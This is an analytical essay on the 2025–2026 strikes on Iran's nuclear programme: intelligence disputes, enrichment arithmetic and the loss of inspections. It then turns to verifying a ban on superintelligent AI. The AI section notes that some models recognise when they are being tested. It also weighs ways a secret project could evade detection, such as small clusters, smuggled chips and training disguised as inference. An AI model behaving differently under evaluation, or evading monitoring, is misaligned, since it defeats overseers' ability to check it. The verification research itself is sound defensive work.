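Supporters of strikes argue that each one deters other governments, because fewer leaders will pay for a secret plant, and fewer foreign companies will supply it, if it is likely to be destroyed. Syria did not rebuild al-Kibar after the 2007 strike, though its civil war began less than four years later and would have made rebuilding very difficult.

Deterrence of this kind is hard to observe, because a leader who decides against a weapons programme may leave no record. In the known cases, the Begin doctrine did not deter Iran from beginning secret enrichment work in the 1980s or Syria from later beginning its reactor.

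Critics answer that governments learn to hide their programmes. Reiter finds that Iraq, North Korea and Iran all sought to disperse and conceal their nuclear facilities after 1981. An analysis excerpted by the History News Network describes the Osirak strike as a one-time benefit for Israel, since later targets would be harder to find and better protected. Strikes may also make governments less willing to accept inspectors, since accepting them did not protect Osirak. The Loop's *How can we protect nuclear facilities?* argues that by tolerating attacks as a way to stop proliferation, governments have gradually weakened the safeguards system and the NPT.

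The evidence that strikes make states hurry is weaker. Iraq spent far more after 1981 but worked inefficiently. Its crash effort came in 1990, after it had invaded Kuwait and could expect a war. When the danger of attack grew after October 2023, Iran's leaders concluded that continuing to brandish their programme might invite an attack, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?* (2026). They quietly advanced weapons-related work while trying to lower tensions, but did not rush to build a weapon.

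Israel and the United States attacked anyway, and the article finds that Iran became less secure as its nuclear capability grew between 2023 and 2025. Another government could conclude that it should stay well away from the threshold. It could equally conclude that stopping just short of a bomb is the most dangerous position, and that North Korea was wiser to keep going until it had one.

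## Iran 2025 and 2026: the estimates, the strikes and what is known since

Iran's enrichment plants and uranium were real, unlike the Iraqi weapons over which the United States went to war in 2003. IAEA inspectors had measured them, so governments argued mainly about what Iran's leaders meant to do with them. Israel and the United States bombed the plants in June 2025 and began a second war in February 2026. By December 2026 inspectors still could not account for the uranium that worried them most.

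### What each side believed before June 2025

The American position dated from a National Intelligence Estimate of November 2007. US agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in autumn 2003, and with moderate confidence that it had not restarted it by mid-2007. A footnote defined the programme as weapon design and secret work on uranium, which excluded the enrichment plant Iran had declared at Natanz. Iran could therefore move much closer to a bomb without having a weapons programme under that definition.

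The Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, a 2015 agreement between Iran and six world powers, capped Iran's uranium enrichment at 3.67% and kept the country about a year away from having enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. President Trump withdrew the United States from the agreement in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the agreement's limits the next year. By October 2023 Iran could have produced enough material for its first bomb within weeks, according to *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, by Eric Brewer, a former US intelligence analyst on Iran.

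On 25 March 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, told the Senate that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon. She said its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, had not reauthorised the weapons programme he suspended in 2003, but that Iran's stock of enriched uranium was unprecedented for a state without nuclear weapons. In June, when reporters reminded Trump of her testimony, he replied that he didn't care what she had said and that Iran was very close to a bomb. Gabbard then wrote that Iran could produce one within weeks to months if it decided to. Her two statements were compatible, because Iran could have the ability to build a bomb without having decided to do so.

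In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran ran a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003, and found no credible sign of such work after 2009. On 12 June 2025 its Board found Iran in non-compliance by 19 votes to three, with 11 abstentions, because Iran had not explained uranium traces at undeclared sites. Western officials suspect that the traces come from the programme that ended in 2003, according to Daily Sabah's *Nuclear watchdog refers Iran to UNSC for first time in 2 decades*. The vote was therefore weak evidence that Iran was building a bomb in 2025, though it was good evidence that Iran had deceived inspectors.

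Israel thought Iran had kept the core of the old programme alive. In 2018 its agents had stolen an Iranian archive that described a plan for five warheads. Around March 2024 American and Israeli intelligence detected Iranian scientists doing computer modelling, metallurgy and work on explosives that could help them build a bomb. US officials did not regard this as a renewed weapons programme, but by July their agencies had dropped a standard sentence saying that Iran was not doing the key work needed for a testable device. Brewer writes that in late 2024 or early 2025 Iran reportedly began exploring a cruder bomb that it could build faster.

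| Question in June 2025 | US agencies | Israel | IAEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did weapons work stop in 2003? | Yes, as an organised programme | Iran secretly kept key parts of it | The coordinated effort stopped; some activities continued until 2009 |
| How much uranium at 60%? | Accepted the IAEA's figures | Accepted the IAEA's figures | 440.9 kg |
| What was the recent research for? | It would shorten the path to a bomb if leaders chose one | Iran was starting to turn its uranium into a weapon | No proof of a systematic effort to build one |
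| Had Khamenei ordered a bomb? | No | Not yet, according to its intelligence services | Does not judge intent |
| How long would a bomb take? | Three to six months | Netanyahu: perhaps a year, perhaps a few months | Gave no estimate |

Press reports at the time also cited an American estimate that Iran was up to three years away from a weapon it could deliver to a target.

The factual disagreement was limited to how much of the old programme had survived and whether the new research was preparation for a possible order to build a weapon or had begun to carry one out. The larger disagreement was about risk. American policy had been to watch for the order and act once it was given. Israel's government feared that the last steps would be quick and hard to see, since modelling and metalwork need only offices and workshops.

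Yet Brewer thinks Israel's intelligence was so good that its leaders expected to notice a dash for the bomb in time to stop it. If they were that confident, they could have waited, so fear of missing the order to build one does not fully explain the attack. Israel also had an opportunity that might not last. It had destroyed Iran's best air defences and crippled Hezbollah, Iran's strongest ally in Lebanon, and Trump, unlike Biden, was willing to let it strike. Israel feared, too, that Iran would soon mass-produce ballistic missiles.

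### Why being close to a bomb did not protect Iran

Iran had hoped that its ability to build a bomb would deter such an attack. In January 2024 the head of its nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, said that Iran had already achieved deterrence without a weapon. That April Iran fired more than 300 missiles and drones at Israel, in reply to an attack on its consulate in Syria. The general responsible for defending Iran's nuclear sites then warned that an Israeli attack on them could make Iran rethink its nuclear doctrine. Israel responded with a small strike that destroyed air-defence equipment protecting one of the sites.

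Iranian officials may have thought that threatening to build a bomb had worked. In October 2024, after another Iranian missile attack, Israel hit missile factories, air defences and a building once used for nuclear weapons research. It did not hit the enrichment plants, but Brewer attributes this mainly to US pressure. By then Iran was threatening to build a bomb less often in public.

Fuhrmann has argued that the ability to build a bomb can deter attack, provided that the state can make nuclear material, has a lot at stake, and is not clearly set on a weapon. Brewer finds that Iran met all three conditions and that deterrence still failed. He argues that its programme was advanced enough to alarm its enemies and exposed enough to tempt them to attack. Iran also could not carry out its threat to build a bomb quickly, because it needed months to do so and an attacker could keep bombing during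 that time.

The threat had some early success against the United States. The US government held off censuring Iran at IAEA meetings in November 2023 and March 2024, partly because it feared that Iran would respond by enriching more. The thinking of Iran's leaders is less certain, since Brewer had to reconstruct it from public statements, press reports and conversations with foreign officials.

### Twelve days in June

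Israel attacked on 13 June 2025 with about 200 aircraft. It killed several of Iran's top commanders and, over the following days, more than a dozen nuclear scientists. At Natanz it destroyed an above-ground plant where Iran enriched uranium to 60%. It also cut the power to the underground halls, which probably damaged the centrifuges there. At Isfahan it hit the plants that turned uranium into gas for enrichment and into metal.

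Israel had no bomb that could reach the enrichment plant at Fordow, which lies about 80 to 90 metres inside a mountain. On 22 June seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 bombs of 13.6 tonnes each, 12 on Fordow and two on Natanz. A submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan. By the time a ceasefire took hold on 24 June, the war had killed more than 1,000 people in Iran and about 30 in Israel.

Officials began to disagree about the damage within hours.

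| Date | Source | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 22 June 2025 | President Trump | The enrichment plants were "completely and totally obliterated" |
| 24 June | Defense Intelligence Agency, leaked early draft with low confidence | A delay of months |
| 25 June | CIA | Severe damage; key facilities would take years to rebuild |
| 25 June | Israel Atomic Energy Commission | A delay of many years |
| Late June | Rafael Grossi, IAEA | Iran could be enriching again within months |
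| 2 July | Pentagon | A delay of one to two years |

Several of these estimates could be true together because they measured different things. The CIA estimated how long Iran would take to rebuild large plants, whereas Grossi estimated how soon it might have a few groups of centrifuges running somewhere. A state needs large plants to make fuel for electricity, but if it already has uranium enriched to 60%, it can make a bomb using a small plant.

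The official American figures became public almost a year later, in The Straits Times' *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear programme, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from May. According to its sources, US agencies believed before the 2025 strikes that Iran could produce the material for a bomb and build one in about three to six months. The sources said that the agencies estimated nine months to a year after those strikes, and that the 2026 war had not changed this estimate.

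The strikes therefore added about six months to the time Iran would need to build a bomb once its leaders gave the order. How long they actually delay a bomb depends on whether and when that order comes. If it never comes, the strikes delayed nothing, and if it comes in five years, the extra time will depend on what Iran has rebuilt by then.

### Why 440 kilograms of uranium matter most

The strikes destroyed or badly damaged all three enrichment plants known to be operating, yet the estimate rose by only about six months. The main reason is that Iran had already done almost all of the enrichment work. Engineers measure this work in separative work units (SWU). To make P kilograms of product from F kilograms of feed, leaving W kilograms of waste, centrifuges must perform

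SWU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F), where V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x))

and each x is the share of U-235 in that batch of uranium. Suppose a bomb needs 25 kg of uranium at 90%. If Iran starts from 60% and leaves waste at 20%, it needs about 44 kg of feed and 56 SWU. If it starts from natural uranium and leaves waste at 0.3%, it needs about 5,500 kg of feed and 4,800 SWU, or 86 times as much work.

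Iran's advanced IR-6 centrifuge performs roughly 5 separative work units a year, so a linked group of 174 would perform 870. Running without interruption, the group could enrich enough 60% uranium to 90% for one bomb in just over three weeks. Starting from natural uranium, it would need five and a half years. At 44 kg a bomb, Iran's stock of 60% uranium is enough for ten bombs, which matches the IAEA's count. Brewer adds that Iran could use 60% uranium directly in a crude device.

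The stock is also easy to move. Iran keeps it as a compound of uranium and fluorine in cylinders about the size of diving tanks, which fit on a few lorries. On the day Israel attacked, Iran told the IAEA it would take special measures to protect its nuclear material. The agency believes about half the stock was in tunnels at Isfahan, but it has been unable to check. American bombs could not reach those tunnels. Early in 2026 US officials considered sending ground troops to retrieve the uranium, which The Straits Times described as dangerous.

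If the final enrichment takes only weeks, most of the nine months to a year must go on other work. Iran would probably have to dig out the cylinders, start up a hidden plant, turn the gas into metal without its plant at Isfahan, and build a device without the scientists Israel killed. It is hard to estimate how long each step would take. The attacks may also have had effects that an estimate in months doesn't clearly show. David Albright, the former weapons inspector, thinks the killings made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work. "Knowledge can't be bombed," he said, "but know-how certainly can be destroyed." Secretary of State Marco Rubio has argued that wrecking Iran's air defences also reduced the danger, because Iran could no longer protect its sites while rushing to build a bomb.

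### The case for a second war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. Trump had said in his State of the Union address that month that Iran was "starting it all over", and the White House spoke of an "imminent nuclear threat" (Blake, 2026, *Takeaways from intelligence officials’ testimony amid war with Iran*). On 4 March Trump told congressional leaders, "If we didn't hit within two weeks, they would've had a nuclear weapon." American agencies estimated at the time that Iran would need nine months to a year to build one. On 3 March Grossi had said that the IAEA had no evidence that Iran was building a bomb.

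Joe Kent, the director of the National Counterterrorism Center, resigned on 17 March. He wrote that Iran "posed no imminent threat to our nation" and that Israel and its American lobby had pressed the United States into war, which Trump denied. Kent was an imperfect witness because his agency analysed terrorism, not nuclear programmes, and he had ties to far-right figures and had refused to disown conspiracy theories. But Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, who opposed many of Kent's views, agreed with him that there was no credible evidence of an imminent threat. Kim (2026), in *Joe Kent, top counterterrorism official, says Iran posed no imminent threat*, also reports Trump's reply that Kent had always been "weak on security".

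The next day Gabbard appeared before the committee. Her written statement said that the strikes of June 2025 had "obliterated" Iran's enrichment programme and that Iran had made no effort since then to rebuild its ability to enrich. It also said that Iran had buried the entrances to the bombed underground sites and closed them with cement. Gabbard left this passage out when she read the statement aloud. *Gabbard Says Iran Did Not Rebuild Nuclear Program After 2025 Strikes* (Hall and Schneid, 2026) reports that Warner accused her of omitting the parts that contradicted the president. She answered that time had been running short.

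Senator Jon Ossoff then asked Gabbard whether the passage was still the agencies' assessment, and she said it was. When he asked whether the agencies had judged Iran an imminent nuclear threat, she replied that only the president could determine what was imminent. She did say that Iran "maintained the intention to rebuild", according to CBS News' *Gabbard says Iranian regime is "intact but largely degraded" at Senate hearing* (2026).

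Judging how soon a threat might arrive is ordinary intelligence work, though the president decides what to do about it. *Gabbard says president, not intelligence community, determines imminent threats* (Jacobson, 2026) quotes Stephen Marrin, who directs a university programme in intelligence analysis, as saying it was "absolutely" the agencies' responsibility to assess how imminent the Iranian threat was. Because of Gabbard's answer, the public never heard whether the agencies had done so.

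Defenders of the war gave three different replies:

- The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said he disagreed with Kent. He called Iran a constant threat that had "posed an immediate threat at this time", and said the intelligence gave no sign that it had abandoned its nuclear ambitions, as Fox News' *Gabbard defers to Trump on 'imminent threat'* reported.
- Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that briefings had shown Iran to be very close to a nuclear enrichment capability and to be building missiles faster than the region could cope with. He was convinced that waiting would have led to mass American casualties.
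- The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that Trump had "strong and compelling evidence" that Iran was going to attack the United States first.

Johnson's claim about enrichment is hard to reconcile with the testimony. Ratcliffe told the senators that Iran had been "unwilling and incapable" of enriching uranium to 60% since the June strikes, according to WHEE's *Gabbard questioned on whether Iran posed ‘imminent nuclear threat’*. The separate claim about missiles may be stronger, but it concerned Iran's neighbours and American forces in the region. US agencies thought Iran could begin to develop a usable missile that could reach the United States before 2035, if it tried.

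The White House did not publish the evidence for Leavitt's claim, so it cannot be checked. Johnson had suggested that the White House believed Israel would attack on its own. If so, the Iranian attack that the White House feared may have been retaliation for an Israeli one.

In 2002 the agencies were wrong about Iraq, and leaders repeated their conclusions without the doubts. In 2026 leaders made the nuclear claim about Iran even though the agencies' published assessment did not support it. Reforms to how analysts weigh their sources cannot prevent leaders from doing this. If officials release better analysis, though, the public can at least see where leaders' claims depart from it.

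The bombing did little to the nuclear programme. American aircraft concentrated on Iran's leaders, conventional forces and arms industry, while Israel hit some nuclear sites, including a uranium-processing plant in late March. Some analysts told The Straits Times that few important nuclear targets remained that either country could destroy easily and safely. During the war, out-of-date intelligence probably led the United States to fire a missile that hit an Iranian elementary school and killed more than 165 people, Kim reports.

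The war also weakened the basis for the American judgement of Iran's intentions. Since 2007 that judgement had rested largely on Khamenei, who had halted the weapons programme and issued a religious ruling against the bomb. He was killed on the first day of the war, so his successors' intentions have to be assessed afresh.

### What inspectors can no longer see

Before June 2025, the IAEA could count Iran's declared centrifuges and weigh its uranium. Iran suspended cooperation in July 2025, and the agency withdrew its remaining inspectors. Some returned in August to watch the refuelling of the Bushehr power station, and others later visited sites that the bombing had missed. A deal reached in Cairo that September was meant to restore wider access, but it broke down after Britain, France and Germany triggered the return of UN sanctions, and Iran declared it void in November. No inspector has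 entered the bombed enrichment plants since the June attack.

On 12 June 2025 Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors were due to visit on 13 June, the day the bombing started. Seventeen months later the agency reported that it did not know the plant's exact location or status, or whether it contained nuclear material (Cyprus Mail, 2026). Diplomats believe the plant is in the same tunnels as much of the uranium. If they are right, Iran may have both uranium and a place to enrich it under one mountain, though nobody has said publicly that the plant has any working centrifuges.

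The purpose of a site near Natanz that outside analysts call Pickaxe Mountain is also uncertain. Iran began tunnelling there in 2020, after sabotage destroyed a centrifuge assembly hall, and said the new site would replace that hall. Analysts estimate from satellite images that the underground halls may be deeper than those at Fordow. Neither Israel nor the United States bombed the mountain in June 2025, and images from that autumn showed construction continuing. The site may be the assembly plant that Iran described, but it is also large enough for enriching uranium or storing it. Analysts cannot tell from satellite images which use Iran intends, and Iran has not let inspectors in.

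Without inspectors, finding no sign of a secret enrichment plant is weaker evidence that none exists. Suppose analysts think there is a 20% chance that Iran has one. If inspectors and spies together would find such a plant 80% of the time, a year without any sign of one lowers the chance to about 5%. If spies and satellites alone would find it only 30% of the time, a year without any sign lowers the chance only to about 15%. Gabbard's statement that Iran had made no effort to rebuild may well have been correct, since Israel and the United States had penetrated the programme deeply, but the IAEA had no way to confirm it.

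### The June memorandum and the stalemate

The two sides agreed a truce on 7 April 2026, and the United States began a naval blockade of Iranian ports on 13 April. In June they signed a 14-point memorandum setting out the principles of a settlement. American officials said the memorandum would require Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, and would waive sanctions without ending them permanently, according to AP's *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum* (2026). Dilution would have dealt with the main danger directly, because Iran would have had to repeat the enrichment work. On 24 June Grossi said inspections would go ahead and that he was working on the practical details, according to Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026).

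They did not go ahead at the bombed sites. The United States and Iran were exchanging attacks again within days. RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Official Says* reported a promise to stop, but it did not last. The memorandum and its nuclear terms collapsed because of a dispute, started by the war, over who would control shipping in the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. Washington had suspended the blockade on 18 June and resumed it on 13 July, according to the Russian magazine Expert (2026).

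Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a conflict-research organisation, called the IAEA Board's September report to the Security Council "an exercise in futility" in Gulf News' *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*. In November the United States and its European allies accused Iran of "stonewalling", Murphy reported. Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that blaming Iran for the lost monitoring reversed cause and effect, according to the Iranian state outlet PressTV's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026). Eslami said the IAEA could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the attacks, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026).

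Iran's mission in Vienna also claimed that information from inspectors could help attackers choose targets. The Jewish Press editorial *Debunking Iran's Most Recent Nuclear Inspection Stonewall* (2026) rejects these arguments. It points out that no clause in the NPT suspends inspections until the agency makes a political statement, and it argues that openness is Iran's best protection against attack. The first point is sound, but inspectors were visiting Iran's plants almost daily when Israel bombed them, which counts against the second.

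In early December the United States and Iran were neither at peace nor in full-scale war, having traded limited strikes through October and November. On 1 December Trump said he no longer wanted a peace deal in any form and would keep up the blockade for as long as necessary. On 4 December Mohsen Rezaei, Iran's top security official, said the strait would stay closed until the United States met all seven of Iran's conditions. That day Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to strike again once it had a new government, according to CBS News' *Iran doubles down on demands to end war*. Qatar and Pakistan were still trying to restart talks. Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, had called giving up the enriched uranium a "red line", and inspectors were still barred from the bombed sites.

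In late November, Israel's defence minister, Israel Katz, also accused Iran of developing chemical weapons and said Israel would not allow it to acquire them. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) noted that he did not say where the work was taking place or how far it had got. Iran called the claim propaganda. Iran belongs to the Chemical Weapons Convention, so other members could ask the OPCW for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspect site. No member has ever requested one.

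### Whether the strikes were worth it

Michael Eisenstadt warned in 2004 against treating Osirak as a model for Iran, but his *The Risk and Reward of Preventive Strikes Against Iran* (2025) is one of the more careful defences of the June 2025 strikes. He calls them a major gamble that upended a dangerous situation, in which Iran was accumulating highly enriched uranium, resuming weapons-related research and preparing to expand its missile force, all of which would have made a later strike harder. He accepts that the attack could strengthen Iranians who want a bomb, but argues that it also helps those who prefer to stop short of building one. As long as Israel can spy on the programme and reach it by air, an attempt to build a bomb could bring another attack before it succeeded.

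Eisenstadt argued that the value of the strikes would depend on whether Israel and the United States could turn their military gains into a better nuclear agreement or keep Iran from rebuilding by other means. Fifteen months later they had no agreement. They had apparently prevented a large-scale return to enrichment, but the effort had brought a second war, a blockade and the disruption of a major oil route. Jay Clayton, Gabbard's successor, told Congress in November that threats from Iran to Americans at home and abroad had increased substantially, according to The Straits Times.

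Critics can argue that the bombing achieved less than the 2015 agreement had. Under the agreement, Iran needed about a year just to make the material for a bomb, and inspectors would have seen it trying. After the strikes, it needed nine months to a year to make the material and build the bomb, with no inspectors at the sites that mattered. Defenders answer that the United States had left the deal seven years earlier, that its main limits were due to expire by 2031, and that the real choice in June 2025 was between striking and watching Iran's stock of enriched uranium grow. American and Iranian negotiators had planned to meet on 15 June, and no one can know what that meeting would have produced.

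The strongest point in favour of the strikes is that Iran is not known to have enriched any uranium since. Before the attack, it was producing enough uranium enriched to 60% for another bomb roughly every month or two. If it had continued at that pace until December 2026, it could have had material for about 20 bombs instead of ten. But that difference matters little if Iran intends to build only one or two, and enough uranium for those is still missing.

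## What intelligence could establish about a forbidden AI project

Until June 2025 inspectors could weigh Iran's uranium and measure how far Iran had enriched it, but governments still disagreed about what the uranium was for. An agreement against artificial superintelligence (ASI) would have to rely on weaker evidence. Intelligence agencies could probably find a large data centre, but from outside they would struggle to tell what its computers were doing. There is no accepted way to measure how close an AI system is to superintelligence.

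Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their draft limits training, the process in which computers adjust an AI model's internal numbers to improve its performance. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations (FLOP) and require approval for runs above 10^22. Owners would have to keep any cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 NVIDIA H100s at a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

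### What each sign shows

Most signs of large-scale training show only that a data centre exists. Sales records can show who bought the chips without showing where they went. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch has matched just 15% of the total to specific buildings, although it looked only for large sites.

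Satellites can photograph construction, substations and power lines. Cooling equipment is the best sign that a building is a data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s fits into about 2,000 square metres but gives off about 10 MW of heat, so it needs cooling towers or large chillers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a tower on such a small building stands out. Infrared images may show that the site is in use, because a busy data centre stays at nearly the same temperature all day. But satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from other kinds, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025).

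Electricity records can show that a site uses a lot of power and that its use hardly changes between day and night, but smelters, paper mills, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines have the same pattern. Hiring records are a little more informative, since a company that recruits experts in training large models probably intends to train one. But it may be planning a training run that the agreement allows.

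To learn what a data centre is running, an intelligence agency needs access to the machines or evidence from people who know. An intercepted plan or a whistleblower could reveal the size and purpose of a training run. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) considers whistleblowers and intelligence gathering probably the most effective ways to find covert projects, and suggests paying whistleblowers and offering asylum to them and their families. These rewards could also attract people who make up evidence, as the prospect of asylum may have attracted Curveball before the Iraq War.

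### How fast a cluster could break the limit

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion operations a second at a standard level of precision. If training uses 40% of that capacity, 16 chips together perform

16 × 989 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 6.3 × 10^15 operations a second.

A run of 10^24 operations would then take about five years (1.6 × 10^8 seconds), or about three days on 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues estimate two years and 1.2 days respectively, because they assume 50% use of the chips' capacity and less precise arithmetic, which the chip performs twice as fast.

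Each H100 draws about 700 watts, so 10,000 of them draw 7 MW, or about 10 MW with cooling and other equipment. That is modest for an industrial site. Some American cryptocurrency mines draw up to 500 MW, and a data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about 100 MW. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW worldwide at 335 to 1,325, which was probably an undercount because it missed many Chinese and company-owned sites.

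| H100s | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | What is visible from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 16 kW | 5 years | Nothing unusual |
| 100 | 100 kW | 10 months | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1 month | Chillers like those on a hospital or hotel |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | Cooling towers or large chiller plants |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | Substations and transmission lines |

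These times assume that the chips work together equally well at every size.

A cluster of 1,000 chips could therefore break the limit in a month while looking like an ordinary commercial building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW but that smaller ones are much harder to detect. They rely on a test in which an automated classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is a single analysis of public data and that intelligence agencies may do better.

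An agency that detected a training run on 10,000 chips or more from a jump in power use would have only about three days before the run finished. Useful warning would have to come earlier, while the owner was buying chips and putting up the building.

A higher limit would be easier to police. Two of the other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examine would ban training only above 10^27 FLOP. A run of that size would take 10,000 chips eight years and 100,000 chips ten months, so anyone who wanted to finish quickly would need a conspicuous site. But this advantage would not last if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a level of ability that takes 10^27 FLOP to reach today would take 10^24 in a little over six years.

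This is why their draft also restricts research and sets its limit low. The limit is below the roughly 3 × 10^24 operations used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in 2025. By the middle of that year developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 operations, and none was superintelligent. Proof that someone had exceeded the limit would therefore show that they had broken the agreement, but not that they were close to ASI.

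### What is harder than in the nuclear case

Inspectors have no measurement for AI equivalent to those they use for nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check independently. An inspector who measures uranium enriched to 60% knows how much enrichment remains before it reaches 90%, and a rival government's inspector would get the same answer. Similarly, under a 1987 missile treaty, inspectors measured the neutrons from a missile's warheads to tell a banned missile from a permitted one that looked identical.

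Training compute is the closest equivalent to a uranium enrichment level, but it doesn't measure what a model can do. Evaluators can test a finished model if its owner hands it over. Even then, Scher notes, they cannot establish an upper limit on its abilities, and some models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can safely test whether an AI meets that definition, so the agreement presumes that any unauthorised development beyond its limits is aimed at superintelligence. Agencies therefore do not have to judge intent, which caused so much trouble over Iran. But the agreement treats a company that trains a chatbot beyond the limits without permission the same as a government that is secretly trying to build superintelligence. Leaders deciding how to respond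 would still want to know which of the two they faced.

They would also want to know how near the danger was, and experts disagree about that. Scher and colleagues cite independent forecasters whose median dates for AI that can automate AI research range from 2028 to 2033. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, think AI could surpass the smartest humans in the 2020s or 2030s. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, declines to predict whether even human-level AI will emerge, and adds that its emergence might be "neither discrete nor observable". American and Israeli estimates of how long Iran needed to build a bomb differed by months, even though both governments knew what a bomb was and which steps remained.

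Forbidden training is also hard to distinguish from ordinary commercial work. The chips that train a model can also run finished models for customers (inference). Training usually needs much faster connections between chips, but satellite images don't show the cables. Even an inspector who knew that a site was training a model would need records to tell an approved run of 10^23 operations from a forbidden one of 10^24, because on the same chips the main difference is that the forbidden run takes ten times as long.

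Research leaves even less evidence to find. Scher reports an analysis which found that about half of the technical innovations behind DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3, a model from the American company Meta, had taken fewer than eight H100s to develop. The draft would let anyone keep twice that many unmonitored. He knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who want to be sure of an idea need more chips, which makes them easier to detect.

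Secret projects also need people, who may reveal them. Scher estimates that thousands or tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier AI, few enough for intelligence agencies to track. But if AI systems come to do most of the research, a project could run with chips and very few staff, and agencies would lose many potential informants.

Finally, evidence of a past training run can disappear. Uranium particles stayed at undeclared Iranian sites for years after work there ended, but a chip keeps no such residue. Unless someone recorded the chip's activity, inspectors who arrived a month later might learn nothing from it. By then, the trained model's owners could also have copied it to another country, since it is a file.

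### What is easier

Iraq could make much of its enrichment equipment in its own workshops, but no country can secretly make leading AI chips today. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost all of the most advanced processors. Three firms make the memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at a few factories could track nearly every new chip from production onward, although China is developing its own supply chain.

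Chips that have already left the factory are a bigger problem. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million have no traceable owner. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. A million missing chips would be enough for 100 clusters of 10,000, compared with about ten bombs from the uranium that inspectors cannot account for in Iran.

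Large AI data centres are easier to find than many nuclear sites. The plant at Fordow is inside a mountain, but a big data centre usually stands in the open and needs heavy power lines. An owner could bury the lines, but satellite images would show the digging. Barnett and Scher think governments can probably see a good deal of each other's AI projects as long as the most advanced training takes many thousands of chips, but they warn that this could change.

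Private researchers can do some of this work too. Epoch AI combines building permits, company documents and satellite images to confirm where large data centres are. In 2002 outsiders had little chance of checking what American officials said about Iraqi laboratories. Today they could check a claim that a large data centre exists at a particular place, but not what it is training.

Deliberate concealment weakens these advantages. Koopmanschap and Barten say hiding 100,000 chips would be difficult, but nobody can rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

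### How ready the verification methods are

Much of the research on verifying AI agreements comes from people who want such an agreement, so the gaps they report deserve particular attention. Several of their methods copy nuclear practice. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), for instance, proposes that inspectors check the design of data centres for hidden rooms, as the IAEA does at nuclear plants. Governments could use some of the methods much sooner than others.

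| Method | What it could establish | Readiness | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Where large data centres are | Usable within a year | Miss most small sites |
| Sales and factory records | Who received the chips | Usable now | Smuggling and resale |
| Location checks built into chips | Where each chip is | Simple in principle, but current chips are not secure enough | Owners can fake the location |
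| Inspectors and cameras | Which chips are at a declared site | Routine at nuclear plants | Cannot cover a site nobody has found |
| Power measurements | Whether chips are training a model | Early experiments | Other work can look like training |
| Repeating a declared run | Whether the owner described it truthfully | Needs more research | Covers only declared work |
| Automated review of code | Whether a company is using forbidden new methods | Similar tools already look for software bugs | A company may bypass or trick the reviewer |
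| Whistleblowers and interviews | Secret projects and their purpose | Usable now | People may lie or stay silent |

Chip tracking would help most in locating chips whose owners are already known. Existing chips would need new software to report their location, and their owners could choose not to install it. A state could probably also defeat the security features of today's chips. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to develop built-in controls that could withstand a competent government trying to cheat undetected. Until then, they see no good alternative to gathering the chips in known places and sending inspectors.

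Researchers have made the most visible progress with power measurements. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) describes a test on a single NVIDIA H200, a successor to the H100. The researchers made 930 five-second recordings of its power draw while it ran 17 language models and 25 programs unrelated to AI. Their software distinguished training from inference and from other computing with 97% accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. An improved version of the software still detected at least 99% of the training under three of them.

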